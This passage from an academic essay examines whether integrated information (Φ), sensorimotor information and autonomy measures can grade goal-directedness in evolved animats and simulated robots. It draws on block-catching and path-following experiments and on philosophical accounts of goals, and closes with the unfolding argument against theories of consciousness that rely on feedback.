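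On this account, measuring goal-directedness requires specifying a goal, pushing the agent off course and recording where it goes next. The goal is hard to specify even in the maze, where an animat could be heading for the next door or down the corridor for ever. Interventional versions of Φ involve disturbing the units of the brain and examining the next state of those units, but not the animat's position. Fitness comes closer to meeting the requirements, because the control mazes test something like plasticity by giving animats unfamiliar layouts, and the noisy gates test something like persistence by occasionally pushing an animat off course. Fitness under disturbance is therefore a better grade of goal-directedness than Φ on this account.

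Daniel McShea, who also drew the distinction between driven and passive trends, argues in *Upper-directed systems* (2012) that all seemingly goal-directed systems consist of an entity moving within a larger structure. Lee and McShea call that structure a field. For the bacterium it is the chemical gradient, and for a person groping for a light switch in the dark it is the wall. A score computed from a brain's units alone leaves the field out, while sensorimotor information and R at least cross the boundary between agent and world.

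### The observer's best explanation

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, having beliefs and goals means being a system whose behaviour an observer can reliably predict by assuming that it has them. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program does well by assuming that it wants to win, and very badly by trying to trace its circuits. Nobody needs to assume that the marble wants anything, because simple physics is enough to predict where it will go.

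Dennett's account largely avoids making goals depend on the observer, because whether a prediction would succeed does not depend on anyone caring about the result. Bedau rejects a related view, on which a persistent and plastic system has a goal only if people take an interest in the outcome. On that view, undiscovered species would have no goals, while a marble would acquire one as soon as somebody cared about the outcome.

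Some biologists now defend talk of goals in a similar way. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* distinguishes weak teleology from strong. In the weak sense, physics and chemistry could in principle explain the system completely, and a goal is a useful shorthand that may suggest new hypotheses. In the strong sense, only a goal could explain the system, which puts the claim outside biology. In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) also want to judge claims that a system has goals by empirical tests and by whether the claims lead to discovering new capabilities.

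A measure of goal-directedness would take a candidate goal and calculate how much better an observer predicts the agent's behaviour with it than without it. It would give the same grade to two agents that act identically in every situation, which Φ does not guarantee. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, point out that a purely feedforward network can approximate the input-output behaviour of any network with feedback over a limited number of time steps, though it usually needs many more units. Under IIT 3.0, which they use, the feedforward network's Φ is zero. An observer who treated both networks as goal-seeking would predict both equally well.

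### Self-maintaining organisation

A third tradition, which includes the philosophers of biology Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno, finds the source of purpose in the circular dependence among an organism's parts. A heart pumps the blood that feeds it, and the organism persists because its parts maintain the conditions on which they all depend. Mossio and Leonardo Bich write that, for biological systems, "their goal and their own existence are one and the same thing". According to *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, which quotes them, the approach sometimes treats an organism's existence in general as the goal and sometimes the particular conditions of its existence. The difference matters when a system changes, because a change can serve the first goal but may replace the second with a new one.

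By this standard, the animats in the maze have no goals at any level of fitness, because nothing they do keeps their units running. A bad animat lives for as many time steps as a good one but leaves fewer offspring. The agents in Polyworld come closer to meeting the standard because they die if they do not eat, but their food does not rebuild their neurons. A suitable measure would have to grade how far a system's activity maintains the parts that carry it out. Φ also concerns parts that depend on one another, but it measures how well the states of some units determine the states of others one step later. The two units that swap states have a Φ of 2 bits without maintaining anything.

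The account also has trouble with living things. According to *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, systems sometimes have goals that are independent of their survival or run against it. For example, a Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn and dies soon afterwards. *What does it mean to be an agent?* offers a less demanding variant, in which a goal is any stable end state that an adaptive, autonomous system reaches and keeps by compensating for disturbances. This definition again relies on persistence, but only counts it in adaptive, autonomous systems.

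### Who claims what

Few researchers assert every step of the inference from a rising score to goal-directedness. Edlund and colleagues claim only that their measures reflect functional complexity, though they add that integrated information is a good candidate for measuring consciousness.

Tononi and Koch go further, arguing that evolution favours high Φ. When units and connections are limited, they argue, an integrated brain can pack more functions into each unit than a modular one, and so can exploit more of the regularities in a rich environment. They cite the maze experiments as showing that Φ rises monotonically with adaptation, but this overstates the data. Joshi and colleagues found that the minimum Φ rises with fitness, but many animats of low fitness had Φ far above that minimum. Tononi and Koch's argument is meant to explain why consciousness evolved. It treats high Φ as an efficient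 means to fitness when units are scarce, and doesn't involve goals.

The claim closest to step 4 comes from a short commentary, *The integrated information theory of agency*, in which Desmond and Huneman (2022) propose that measures of information integration are easier to interpret as measures of agency than of consciousness. They suggest that this could help consciousness research, because agency and consciousness are "duals" in many but not all respects.

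The proposal avoids the need to know what it is like to be an animat, but it fits badly with behavioural accounts of agency. If outside observers can judge agency by what a system does, a feedback network and a feedforward network that behaves the same way should have equal agency, yet IIT 3.0 gives them different values. Someone could defend the proposal by making internal organisation part of what agency is, but would then have to explain why feedback loops matter to pursuing a goal. The amount of agency also depends on which version of Φ is used. The 2011 version would give 1 bit to a motor that copies its sensor, while later versions would give none to any feedforward network, however well it performed.

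Integration has a more modest use in picking out which things could be agents. In his doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) starts from the usual description of agents as entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. He defines entities, action and perception mathematically but leaves the pursuit of goals undefined. In his definition, every part of an entity makes the other parts more probable. He notes that soap bubbles also have this property, so not every entity is an agent.

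### Four tests

The accounts disagree about what goal-directedness is, but together they suggest what to try if a score is supposed to grade it.

If the score is a property of the agent, it should not change merely because the same brain receives different sensor readings. A goal-directed agent should also cope with new conditions, so a high score should predict how well it copes. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, tested this with block-catching animats that had reached perfect fitness within 30,000 generations. Some had integrated brains and others had modular brains with a Φ of zero, so perfect fitness did not require Φ. When new block sizes fitted the old rules, the integrated animats lost less fitness at first, recovered faster and were still ahead after another 30,000 generations. The smaller initial loss is the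 best evidence here for plasticity, because the brains had not yet changed. Mutation and selection produced the recovery, so it is evidence about lineages. Albantakis and Tononi also tested new block sizes that were neutral to the old rules or reversed them, but they report the advantage only for sizes that fitted the rules.

On a behavioural account of goal-directedness, two brains that act alike in all circumstances must get the same score, even if they are wired differently. A difference in their scores can matter only if internal organisation is part of having a goal, as it is in Albantakis's essay on what it takes for an animat to have goals. That difference would then need a justification other than the score's correlation with fitness, because both brains are equally fit.

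**Does the score fall when fitness is removed?** A score that grades goal-directedness should be low in agents that pursue nothing. If it stays high, that also counts against reading it as a measure of adaptive complexity, because it is registering structure that serves no purpose. The complexity of the unselected populations in Polyworld suggests this can happen. But an agent with low fitness may still pursue something, like the animat that keeps returning to its starting point, so the test has to include a search for other outcomes that the agent reliably brings about.

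One test is to reverse the usual experiment by selecting for the score itself and watching what happens to behaviour. Adami expects measures like sensorimotor information to rise as an agent learns to behave appropriately, but finds it unclear whether maximising them would produce appropriate behaviour. Ralph Linsker's "Infomax" principle, that neural structures evolve to preserve as much information as their constraints allow, gives some reason to expect that it would. If animats bred for high Φ get no better at reaching or keeping any outcome, then Φ rose in the maze because the task required it, and more Φ does not by itself make an agent more goal-directed.

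## Do the scores reflect the task rather than the agent?

Φ and fitness rose together in the maze of Edlund and colleagues, but every animat there had the same task of remembering one bit from one door to the next. A measure that detects this bit will rise with fitness in that maze and may behave differently elsewhere. Albantakis and colleagues kept the animat the same and varied its task across four block-catching games with different memory requirements.

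### Four games for one animat

Their animat has two sensors, up to four internal units and two motors, all binary and free of noise. It moves along the bottom of a world 16 cells wide and 36 high, whose left and right edges join. Its body covers three cells, with a sensor at each end and a blind cell in the middle. Blocks fall one at a time, moving one cell down and one cell sideways at each step, and a block that overlaps the animat at the bottom counts as caught. Fitness is the share of 128 trials in which the animat correctly catches or avoids the block.

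Block sizes determine how much a single sensor reading reveals. In Task 1, the animat must catch blocks one cell wide and avoid blocks three cells wide. Only the large blocks can switch on both sensors at once, so the animat can identify them from that reading and needs memory only to tell which way a block is moving. In Task 2, the blocks to avoid are two cells wide and can never cover both sensors, so the animat must also compare successive readings to tell the sizes apart. Task 3 has four sizes, but one step of memory is still enough to classify them. In Task 4, every block is at least three cells wide, and telling them apart takes at least three time steps of memory.

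For each game, the experimenters evolved 50 populations of 100 animats for 60,000 generations, starting from brains with no connections. They traced one line of descent per population and analysed a brain from it every 512 generations, using Φ as IIT 3.0 defines it. They also counted concepts, which IIT defines as small sets of units that constrain the network beyond what their parts do separately. A brain with four internal units can have at most 15 concepts. The concept count covers the whole brain, whereas Φ covers only units that feed back on one another.

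| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block sizes to catch | 1 | 1 | 1 and 4 | 3 and 6 |
| Block sizes to avoid | 3 | 2 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| Mean final fitness | 94.2% | 94.0% | 82.9% | 79.5% |
| Correlation of Φ with fitness | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of number of concepts with fitness | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Lines, out of 50, where integration rose significantly with fitness | 12 | 24 | 24 | 33 |
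| Highest fitness reached with Φ = 0 | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 89.8% |

Each correlation is an average of 50 coefficients, one per line of descent, so it is not comparable with the correlation of 0.94 found across separate lines in the maze. The games can still be compared with each other, because the animat and the measure stay the same. The correlation for Φ is more than four times as high in Task 4 as in Task 1. The number of concepts correlates with fitness more strongly than Φ does in every game, because a brain can also gain fitness by adding parts that do not feed back on one another, but the strength of that correlation also depends on the game.

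Animats in Task 4 were on average the least fit of the four groups, yet their Φ was significantly higher than in Task 1. Albantakis and colleagues attribute this to the limit of four internal units. So few units can combine only a few successive sensor readings unless there is feedback between them, which lets them hold a longer history. A brain with one internal unit reached 92.2% in Task 1 but only 77.3% in Task 4. All eight lines that passed 90% in Task 4 had evolved a main complex, and the fittest animat, which got 125 of the 128 trials right, had an average Φ of 1.13.

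If Φ graded goal-directedness, the average Task 4 animat would be more goal-directed than the average Task 1 animat, even though it handles only about 80% of blocks correctly, compared with about 95% for the Task 1 animat.

Differences in fitness complicate such comparisons, so Albantakis and colleagues also compared the games at equal fitness. From each harder game, they kept only the fittest lines, so that their average fitness over the last 5,000 generations matched the average in Task 1. This left nine lines in Task 3 and seven in Task 4. Φ was significantly higher in the seven Task 4 lines than in any other game, though the difference from the nine Task 3 lines was only narrowly significant.

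This comparison is between exceptional lines from a hard game and ordinary lines from an easy one. In Task 4, fitter animats tend to have more Φ, so selecting for fitness also selects for Φ. Selecting equally strictly in Task 1 would probably not have removed the difference, because the best lines there had perfect fitness and more than half of them had no Φ. The result for all 50 lines, which involves no selection, is in the same direction.

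### The same goal with poorer equipment

Changing the blocks changes both the goal and the memory requirement. Albantakis and colleagues separated the two by returning to Task 1 and impairing the animats' sensors or motors. They evolved 50 lines with one sensor permanently off, 50 with one motor permanently off, and 50 in which each sensor gave the wrong reading 1% of the time. All three groups still had to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones.

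With one sensor, the animat cannot identify a large block from a single reading, so it must work out the size from a sequence of readings. With one motor, it can move in only one direction. It can still reach any cell by going round, but it has to time its moves over several steps.

| Handicap in Task 1 | Mean fitness | Φ | Sensorimotor information | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
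| None | 94.2% | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| One sensor off | 82.8% | higher | about the same | about the same |
| One motor off | 78.8% | higher | much lower | about the same |
| 1% sensor noise | 88.1% when tested without noise | about the same | about the same | about the same |

Losing a sensor raised Φ and the number of concepts to about the levels of Task 4. Integration rose significantly with fitness in 36 of the 50 lines, compared with 12 when both sensors worked. The 19 fittest one-sensor lines matched the two-sensor animats in fitness and exceeded them in Φ by an even larger margin. Losing a motor also raised Φ, although no animat exceeded 87.5% fitness. Noise made no difference on average. The 20 lines that adapted best to noise had significantly more concepts, but their increase in integration did not reach significance.

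The experimenters' goal was the same in all these runs. The one-sensor animats reached it from fewer of the 128 starting situations, which makes them less plastic in Sommerhoff and Nagel's sense, yet their Φ was higher. In this experiment Φ rose with how much the animats had to rely on memory, which depends on their equipment as well as their world.

The other two measures also reflect the task, but different features of it. Sensorimotor information cannot exceed the entropy of the sensors or of the motors, so it drops when a motor stops working. In Task 1 it started high and fell as the animats evolved memory, while in Task 4 it started low and rose. Predictive information closely followed the variety of states the brain passed through, which depended mainly on how many internal units had evolved. A researcher would judge one-motor animats more goal-directed than intact ones using Φ, less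 goal-directed using sensorimotor information, and equally goal-directed using predictive information.

In these experiments, only motor entropy, which measures how evenly the animat uses its possible moves, reached the same level in every game at equal fitness. It cannot grade goal-directedness either, because an animat that chose its moves by tossing coins would have the highest possible motor entropy.

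### Perfect fitness with and without integration

Thirteen of the 50 lines in the original Task 1 ended with perfect fitness, meaning that their animats did what the experimenters rewarded in all 128 trials. Seven of them had modular brains with a Φ of zero, and six had integrated brains with feedback between units. In Task 2, 22 lines reached perfect fitness, and 16 had integrated brains. That is a larger share, as the memory explanation predicts, but with so few lines, chance could account for the difference.

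Two of the Task 1 lines reached perfect fitness, one after losing integration and the other after gaining it. In the first, fitness and integration rose together at generation 9,216. At generation 13,824 the brain became modular, and fitness jumped as Φ fell to zero. The line later reached perfect fitness with two internal units, each with a loop back to itself. Such loops provide memory but no Φ, since a single unit cannot be divided into parts. The second line stayed at 87.5% fitness for more than 40,000 generations without a main complex. A main complex appeared at generation 51,712, and by the next sample, 512 generations later, fitness was 100%.

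Integrated brains did have one consistent advantage: they could solve the game in more ways. Across all generations with perfect fitness in Task 1, the integrated animats showed 332 different patterns of behaviour and the modular ones 44. A lineage with an integrated brain can therefore change without losing fitness, which may help its descendants if the world changes. But this variety is spread over many animats, so it does not mean that any one of them can reach its goal in more ways.

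In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) asks which of these perfect animats could have goals of their own. The description "it tries to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3" always fits the behavior of all thirteen, but she points out that it merely restates the experimenter's selection rule. She looks instead at whether the animat's units form a unified whole, which in her theory requires a Φ above zero. The integrated brain she discusses meets this requirement, but it has only two internal units and at most three concepts, which could at best specify something like "same" or "different". She thinks such animats are still a long way from having goals.

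On this account, an agent needs a Φ above zero to have goals at all, but more Φ need not mean more goal-directedness. The argument gives no reason to expect the one-sensor animats to be more strongly directed toward catching small blocks than the two-sensor ones. Albantakis also thinks that games of this kind involve little representation for R to measure. Larger block-catching animats reached an R of only about 0.6 bits, which suggests that the task requires little knowledge of the world beyond what the sensors provide.

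### Other animats and a light

Each block-catching animat is alone in its world, but Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2020), in *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats*, put up to 72 identical animats into a world of two rooms joined by a gate. An animat earned a point for passing through the gate, up to four points per trial, and lost 0.075 points for each collision with another animat. It had one sensor for walls and one for other animats, both facing forwards. They varied the size of the group, the animats' equipment and the rules for collisions, and ran each version 30 times for 10,000 generations.

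Among animats with the standard equipment, average Φ was highest in groups of medium or randomly varying size. It was significantly lower in animats that evolved alone and in groups of 36, the same size as the standard group, whose members could pass through one another without penalty. Both kinds of animat evolved higher fitness than the standard group, so here too the easier version of the same goal produced more success and less Φ. With 30 runs each, the results were too noisy to establish most of the other differences between group sizes.

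The animats with sensors on three sides are the hardest case for using Φ as a grade. They had the highest fitness of any animats with the standard collision rules and group size, but their Φ was zero in most runs. Fischer and colleagues then tested all the evolved animats in groups of 21 different sizes and in rooms with unfamiliar walls. Those with three-sided sensors were the most reliable overall, although they did worse than the standard animats in two of the altered conditions. Good performance in conditions an agent has never met is close to what philosophers mean by plasticity, and these animats achieved it with better sensors and usually without integration.

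Limiting an animat's sensors or memory does not always raise Φ. Animats that could not sense one another, or could not tell one another from walls, never evolved reasonable fitness, and their Φ was below the standard group's. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of animats with fewer memory units. In the block-catching games, however, a one-sensor animat could still solve nearly the whole task by remembering more. Φ seems to rise when a task requires memory and the animats evolve it.

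Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a brain with enough units and time steps could solve any of their games with a Φ of zero, so the amount of Φ a game requires also depends partly on the experimenters' cap on units. Raising the cap would test this directly. Fischer and colleagues evolved animats with eight memory units, which did about as well as the standard ones, but could not compute Φ for brains that large.

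Pae and Krichmar compared four behaviours using simulated robots modelled on the vehicles of the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Each robot has two light sensors and two wheels. In vehicle 2B, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so light on the left speeds up the right wheel and turns the vehicle towards the light. Vehicle 3A also heads for the light, while 2A and 3B move away from it. The evolved robots also had four internal units, all connected to one another, and evolution adjusted the connection strengths. Fitness measured how closely a robot's path matched that of an ideal vehicle, whose sensors connected directly to its wheels, not whether the robot reached the light.

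Over 1,000 generations, fitness rose and Φ fell for all four vehicles. This is expected if Φ depends on the memory a task requires, because the ideal vehicle has no memory and its Φ is zero. The vehicles also began with every internal unit connected to every other, so they had integration to lose, whereas the block-catching animats began with no connections and could only gain it. Sheneman, Schossau and Hintze (2019), in *The Evolution of Neuroplasticity and the Effect on Integrated Information*, likewise found that average Φ fell as animats evolved to learn during their lifetimes, because random brains can have high Φ while good performers need only a minimum.

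The Φ of the four vehicles was statistically indistinguishable at the start and differed strongly by the end, though Pae and Krichmar do not say which vehicle ended highest. The difference is less certain than the test suggests, because they took the 25 best robots from each of five runs per vehicle. Robots from the same run are close relatives, so each vehicle has only five independent cases. Most of the robots that still had high Φ at the end came from a single run of vehicle 2B. Part of the fall in Φ may also come from the method, since they estimated the network's transitions from recorded behaviour, which becomes less varied as a robot settles into one path.

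Pae and Krichmar say the fall in Φ fits a change from random to "stereotyped, goal-driven behavior". If they are right, Φ in these robots falls as goal-directedness rises.

### Should a measure of goal-directedness follow the task?

A defender of Φ can accept most of these results. Harder tasks may require more goal-directedness, in which case a good measure should give higher scores on them. Someone who can see a friend across an empty square walks over. In thick fog, the same person has to remember where the friend was standing and keep walking toward that spot without being able to see it. The walk through the fog arguably involves more goal-directedness, even though it succeeds less often. Lee and McShea also hold that one entity can be more goal-directed in some circumstances than in others.

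The fittest animat in Task 4 provides some support for this reply. When it was following a block to the right, two of its three internal units jointly formed a concept that specified the brain's next state, and that state kept the right motor on. Albantakis and colleagues suggest reading this concept as "keep going right", and they found a matching one for the left. An internal state that keeps the animat on course looks more like pursuit than anything in a plain reflex. But they acknowledge that the label is an observer's interpretation, and the evidence comes from one animat.

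The reply also fits what Godfrey-Smith calls the environmental complexity thesis, the idea that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity (*Naturalism and teleology*, 2012, the opening chapter of a book first published in 1996). The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had argued earlier that only variety in an agent's responses can counter variety in its surroundings. If so, more complex environments should produce agents with more complex internal processes.

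But Seth, in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, warns against inferring complex mechanisms from complex behaviour. His example is Herbert Simon's imaginary ant, which follows one rule, turning away from any clump of sand beside it, yet takes an intricate path because of the layout of the beach. Seth argues that selection acts on behaviour and only indirectly on the mechanism behind it. Fischer's three-sided animats are another example, because their extra sensors let a simple brain manage a demanding world.

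The block-catching games offer a rough test of the reply, because difficulty and memory do not always go together. Task 2 was no harder than Task 1, since evolution reached the same average fitness in both, but it required more memory and produced significantly higher Φ. Task 3 was much harder than Task 2 but required about the same memory, and Φ was about the same. In these games, then, Φ rose with memory and not with difficulty. Albantakis and colleagues chose the games for their memory requirements, so they predicted this result. Defenders of the reply would have to argue that a harder task calls for more goal-directedness only when it requires more memory, and the homing torpedo is a counterexample. A wandering target is harder to pursue, but the torpedo can correct its course using only the sound it currently hears.

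### Separating memory from pursuit

Tasks that separate memory from error correction could distinguish the two readings. A robot steering to a light that it can always see, while gusts keep pushing it off course, needs persistence but hardly any memory. An animat reproducing a long fixed sequence of moves with its sensors switched off needs memory but cannot correct for anything that happens to it. If Φ measures goal-directedness, it should be higher in the robot, whereas it should be higher in the animat if it measures the machinery for holding information. Pae and Krichmar's result suggests that the robot would have low Φ, though nobody pushed their robots off course during evolution.

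The perfect Task 1 animats have the same task, equipment and fitness, so they can be compared directly. An experimenter could move each animat a few cells sideways while a block is falling and count how often it still gets the block right. If Φ grades goal-directedness, the six integrated animats should recover more often than the seven modular ones. The nearest existing result is Albantakis and Tononi's finding that integrated animats coped better with new blocks that fitted the old rules. That favours Φ, but it leaves open whether an animat would return to its course after a disturbance.

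Lee and McShea's measures of persistence and plasticity could then grade the animats without using Φ. They would need adapting first, because they assume a goal that attracts the agent and stays roughly in place. A light or a gate is such a goal, but a falling block moves, and half the time the animat's task is to avoid it.

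## Why do equally fit agents get different scores?

Thirteen animats solved Task 1 perfectly and so had equal fitness, but seven had a Φ of zero and six had a Φ above zero. Equally fit animats may behave differently and still get every block right, or they may behave alike but have different wiring. On almost any account, different behaviour could mean different goal-directedness. Different wiring that produces the same behaviour is harder to interpret, and most of the argument about it comes from consciousness research.

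The best collection for studying both is the one Albantakis built for her 2021 comparison, in which she computed about two dozen measures for 97 successful animats.

### Ninety-seven animats on a path

Her animats follow a winding path. They earn a point for each location they visit on it, lose a quarter of a point for each step off it, and gain any time left over when they reach the end. At each turn, a symbol shows whether to go left or right. Three sensors detect whether the animat is on the path, off the path or at a turn, and one or two more read the symbol. The animat also has three motors, up to four internal units and noise-free gates.

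The three versions of the task differ in what the symbols mean. In the fixed condition, 0 always means left and 1 always means right, so the animat can evolve the right response and has nothing to learn. In the two-symbol condition, the meanings are random in each trial, so the animat has to find out which is which and remember it until the end of the path. The four-symbol condition works the same way, but the symbols take two sensors to read.

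Albantakis ran evolution 50 times per condition, for 50,000 generations in the fixed condition and 150,000 in the others. She took one animat from the last generation of each run and kept those that completed every path: all 50 from the fixed condition, 31 from the two-symbol condition and 16 from the four-symbol condition. All 97 also completed two paths their ancestors had never encountered.

The animats are equally good at reaching the end, but their fitness differs slightly because fitness rewards speed and an animat that has to discover the code needs extra steps. Some solved the task without the code. None of the 16 four-symbol animats used both symbol sensors, and the two that used neither must have found a slower way to the end.

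The fixed-condition brains used an average of 1.9 internal units, compared with 3.4 in each of the other conditions. All 97 brains had at least one internal unit with a loop to itself. If these self-loops are not counted, both feedforward and recurrent brains evolved in all three conditions, though most of the fixed-condition brains were feedforward.

### Autonomy as information

Several of the measures come from Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, who wanted to quantify how far a system, as opposed to its surroundings, determines what it does next. One candidate is the predictive information of the agent's own state, $A^* = I(V_{t-1} : V_t)$, where $V$ is the state of the agent. But an agent that passively echoes a regular environment also has a predictable next state. The other candidate therefore discounts whatever the environment's recent history already explains:

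$$A_m = I(V_t : V_{t-1} \mid E_{t-1}, \dots, E_{t-m})$$

Here $E$ is the state of the environment and $m$ is the number of past steps taken into account.

$A^*$ is appropriate when the agent fully controls its environment, and $A_m$ when the agent cannot affect it at all. An animat on a path falls between these cases, because its moves and what it senses affect each other. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases it is unclear from observation whether the agent or the environment caused a correlation, and they define an interventional version for systems whose wiring is known.

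The difference between the two quantities is a third measure, non-trivial informational closure:

$$NTIC_m = A^* - A_m$$

A system is informationally closed if knowing the environment doesn't help predict the system's next state once its present state is known. A stone in a sealed box is trivially closed because its state carries no information about the weather outside. Closure is non-trivial if the system's states carry information about the environment. People often read high non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) as a sign that the system models its world.

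A blinking light shows why that reading is not safe. Suppose the light alternates between on and off, and an observer does not know in advance which comes first. One agent has a unit that copies the light one step late. Another has no sensor, but its internal clock happens to be in step with the light. For both agents $A^*$ is 1 bit, $A_1$ is zero and NTIC is 1 bit. Only an intervention distinguishes them. If someone holds the light off, the copying unit stops alternating but the clock continues. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (Chang, Biehl and colleagues, 2019) calls the first case passive adaptation and the second modelling, but nevertheless proposes NTIC as the level of a system's consciousness.

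NTIC can also be negative. If a unit flips its state whenever a tossed coin shows heads, its present state alone gives no information about its next one, so $A^*$ is zero. Once the coin is known, the present state determines the next one, so $A_1$ is 1 bit and NTIC is −1. A full bit of autonomy is an odd score for this unit, because the coin decides whether it changes state.

Albantakis used the animat's sensors in place of the environment and looked back four steps. Because her gates are deterministic, the last state and the last sensor readings together fix the next state, and the formula reduces to

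$$A_4 = H(O_t, M_t \mid S_{t-1}, \dots, S_{t-4})$$

where $O$ stands for the internal units, $M$ for the motors and $S$ for the sensors. This is simply the uncertainty about the animat's state that remains after someone has read its last four sensor inputs.

The result was close to 0 bits in the fixed condition and about 1 bit in each of the others, and it varied very little among animats in the same condition. In the two-symbol condition, the bit is probably the code for that trial, which the animat worked out more than four steps earlier. The four-symbol animats might have needed more than one bit, but none of them read both symbol sensors.

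Albantakis suspects that the bit would vanish if the formula covered a longer sensor history, since the animat originally got the code from its sensors. In a noiseless brain that always starts from the same state, the full history of sensor readings determines the brain's state, so $A_m$ must eventually reach zero as $m$ increases. The choice of $m$ therefore determines how old a memory must be before it counts as autonomy. Albantakis thinks a measure should not discount memory altogether, because memory frees an agent from its immediate surroundings.

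Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, tracked the same measures while software agents learned by trial and error. One agent collected food from the corners of a small grid, and its state in the formulas was the set of corners it was heading for. Near the end of training, autonomy fell while NTIC rose. When food rarely vanished before the agent got there, the best policy was always to go after it. Under that policy, the information that only the agent's own state provided about its next state was zero, because the food's location determined its next state. So the policy that pursued food most consistently had the least autonomy of this kind. In another task, the agent had to reproduce a repeating pattern, and its success was closely related to the information its memory shared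 with the pattern only when the pattern was mostly hidden.

### Task, wiring and neither

The measures that Albantakis compared respond to different things, even though every animat in the comparison completes every path.

| Measure | Between the three conditions | Between animats in one condition |
|---|---|---|
| $A_4$ from recorded behaviour | about 0, 1 and 1 bit | hardly varies |
| $A_4$ from imposed states | lower in the fixed condition | varies widely |
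| Predictive information | differs between all three | highest in brains with feedback |
| NTIC | differs little | no clear link to Φ |
| Φ (IIT 3.0) | highest average in the two-symbol condition | zero without feedback between units |
| Share of an action that internal units cause | no consistent difference | varies widely |

The top two rows use the same formula, but one applies it to recordings and the other to imposed states. Animats that all walk the same paths pass through similar situations, so recordings miss differences in wiring that imposed states reveal. The two versions correlate at 0.70 across all 97 animats, but part of that correlation comes from the gap between the fixed condition and the others.

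For one measure, intervening on the animats' brains instead of recording them during the task reverses the order of the conditions. Albantakis measured how hard it is to compress a record of the units' activity, a common stand-in for dynamical complexity. The two-symbol animats had the lowest complexity in recordings of the task, but the highest when she held the sensors still, started each brain from every possible state and recorded how it settled down.

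The last row comes from a separate method that Albantakis calls actual causation. For each motor state in a recording, the method finds the earlier sensor and internal states that most strongly account for it. Strength depends on how much would be lost if the link between cause and effect were cut. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, then divides the credit between sensors and internal units. Averaging the internal units' credit over all recorded steps gives the share of the animat's actions that comes from inside.

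The share of an agent's actions caused by its internal units varied greatly within every condition and did not correlate with any other autonomy measure, though it might seem the closest of them all to what people mean by an agent acting for itself. One fixed-condition brain had a Φ of zero and little self-determination, yet internal units caused a large share of its actions. Another had an intermediate Φ and a small internal share.

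But the internal share Albantakis reports covers only direct causes. An internal unit that only relays a sensor reading to a motor counts as a cause of the motor's action, so a large internal share may mean only that the brain has an extra relay. Albantakis notes that the method can also trace the causes of causes, which would expose the relay.

### Why a brain without feedback scores zero

The zeros for Φ follow from its definition in IIT 3.0. The units of a feedforward network can always be ordered so that every connection between different units runs from an earlier unit to a later one. In any group of two or more units, the earliest therefore receives nothing from the rest, so cutting the connections from the others to that unit changes nothing. Φ is the loss at the cut that changes the least, so it is zero regardless of the network's size or the difficulty of what it computes.

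Among brains with feedback, the score can also depend on more than what the brain does. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the system integrated information of IIT 4.0 in small noisy networks. This score is the total loss from the weakest cut, but the weakest cut is chosen by its loss per severed connection. When two cuts that sever different numbers of connections nearly tie on this ratio, a tiny change in the network can switch which one is chosen, and the score jumps.

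In one four-unit network, the value at the tie was 1.13 bits, and an arbitrarily small drop in the reliability of one unit lowered it to 0.33 bits. The rest of the causal structure that the theory describes changed by only 0.02%. He and colleagues searched outwards from the states of 400 random networks and found 849 such jumps, nearly all of which changed the value by 25% to 100%.

Nobody has looked for these jumps among evolved animats, whose gates are often noiseless and whose scores mostly come from IIT 3.0. But the 2011 formula also uses one quantity to choose how to divide the network and a different one as the score. So two animats could in principle have very different Φ while being nearly identical in every other respect.

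### The same behaviour from different wiring

A feedforward brain can produce any behaviour that a recurrent brain produces over a limited time. To remember a bit for ten steps, a recurrent brain can circulate it between two units, while a feedforward brain can pass it down a chain of ten units, one per step. If the chain has a unit for every step of the animat's life, the brain still holds every past sensor reading, and other units can combine the readings as the task requires.

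At the extreme, the brain can be a table that lists the right output for every possible history of inputs, as in the example from *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026). For one on-off sensor and histories of up to $T$ steps, the table needs $2^{T+1}-2$ entries, which is more than two million for 20 steps.

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turned this fact against theories that tie consciousness to feedback, including IIT. Their argument has four premises:

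1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, based on what people report.
2. Any recurrent system has a feedforward counterpart with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment on inputs and outputs can tell the two apart.
4. Researchers cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because its connection with consciousness is what they are trying to find out.

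They conclude that if the feedforward counterpart can be conscious, these theories are false, and if it cannot, no experiment could show that.

Φ can also be raised without changing what a network computes. Doerig and colleagues take a feedforward network, insert a component with a high Φ, then add a feedforward stage that undoes the component's effect on the signal. The network computes the same function as before, but its Φ can be made arbitrarily high. An animat would need only two spare internal units that swap states and connect to nothing else. They would give it a main complex without changing its behaviour.

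Defenders of IIT accept that systems can match in this way. In their paper on IIT 4.0, Albantakis and colleagues describe three small systems that count coins and switch on an output at the eighth coin. The systems also go through equivalent sequences of overall states, but their causal structures differ. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the three are different things even though they do the same thing.

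*Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) rules out the explanation that feedback saves units and Φ measures how well a brain uses a limited number of them. That explanation is plausible because feedforward networks often need many more units. Hanson and Walker therefore look for feedforward counterparts with exactly as many states as the original and the same transitions between them.

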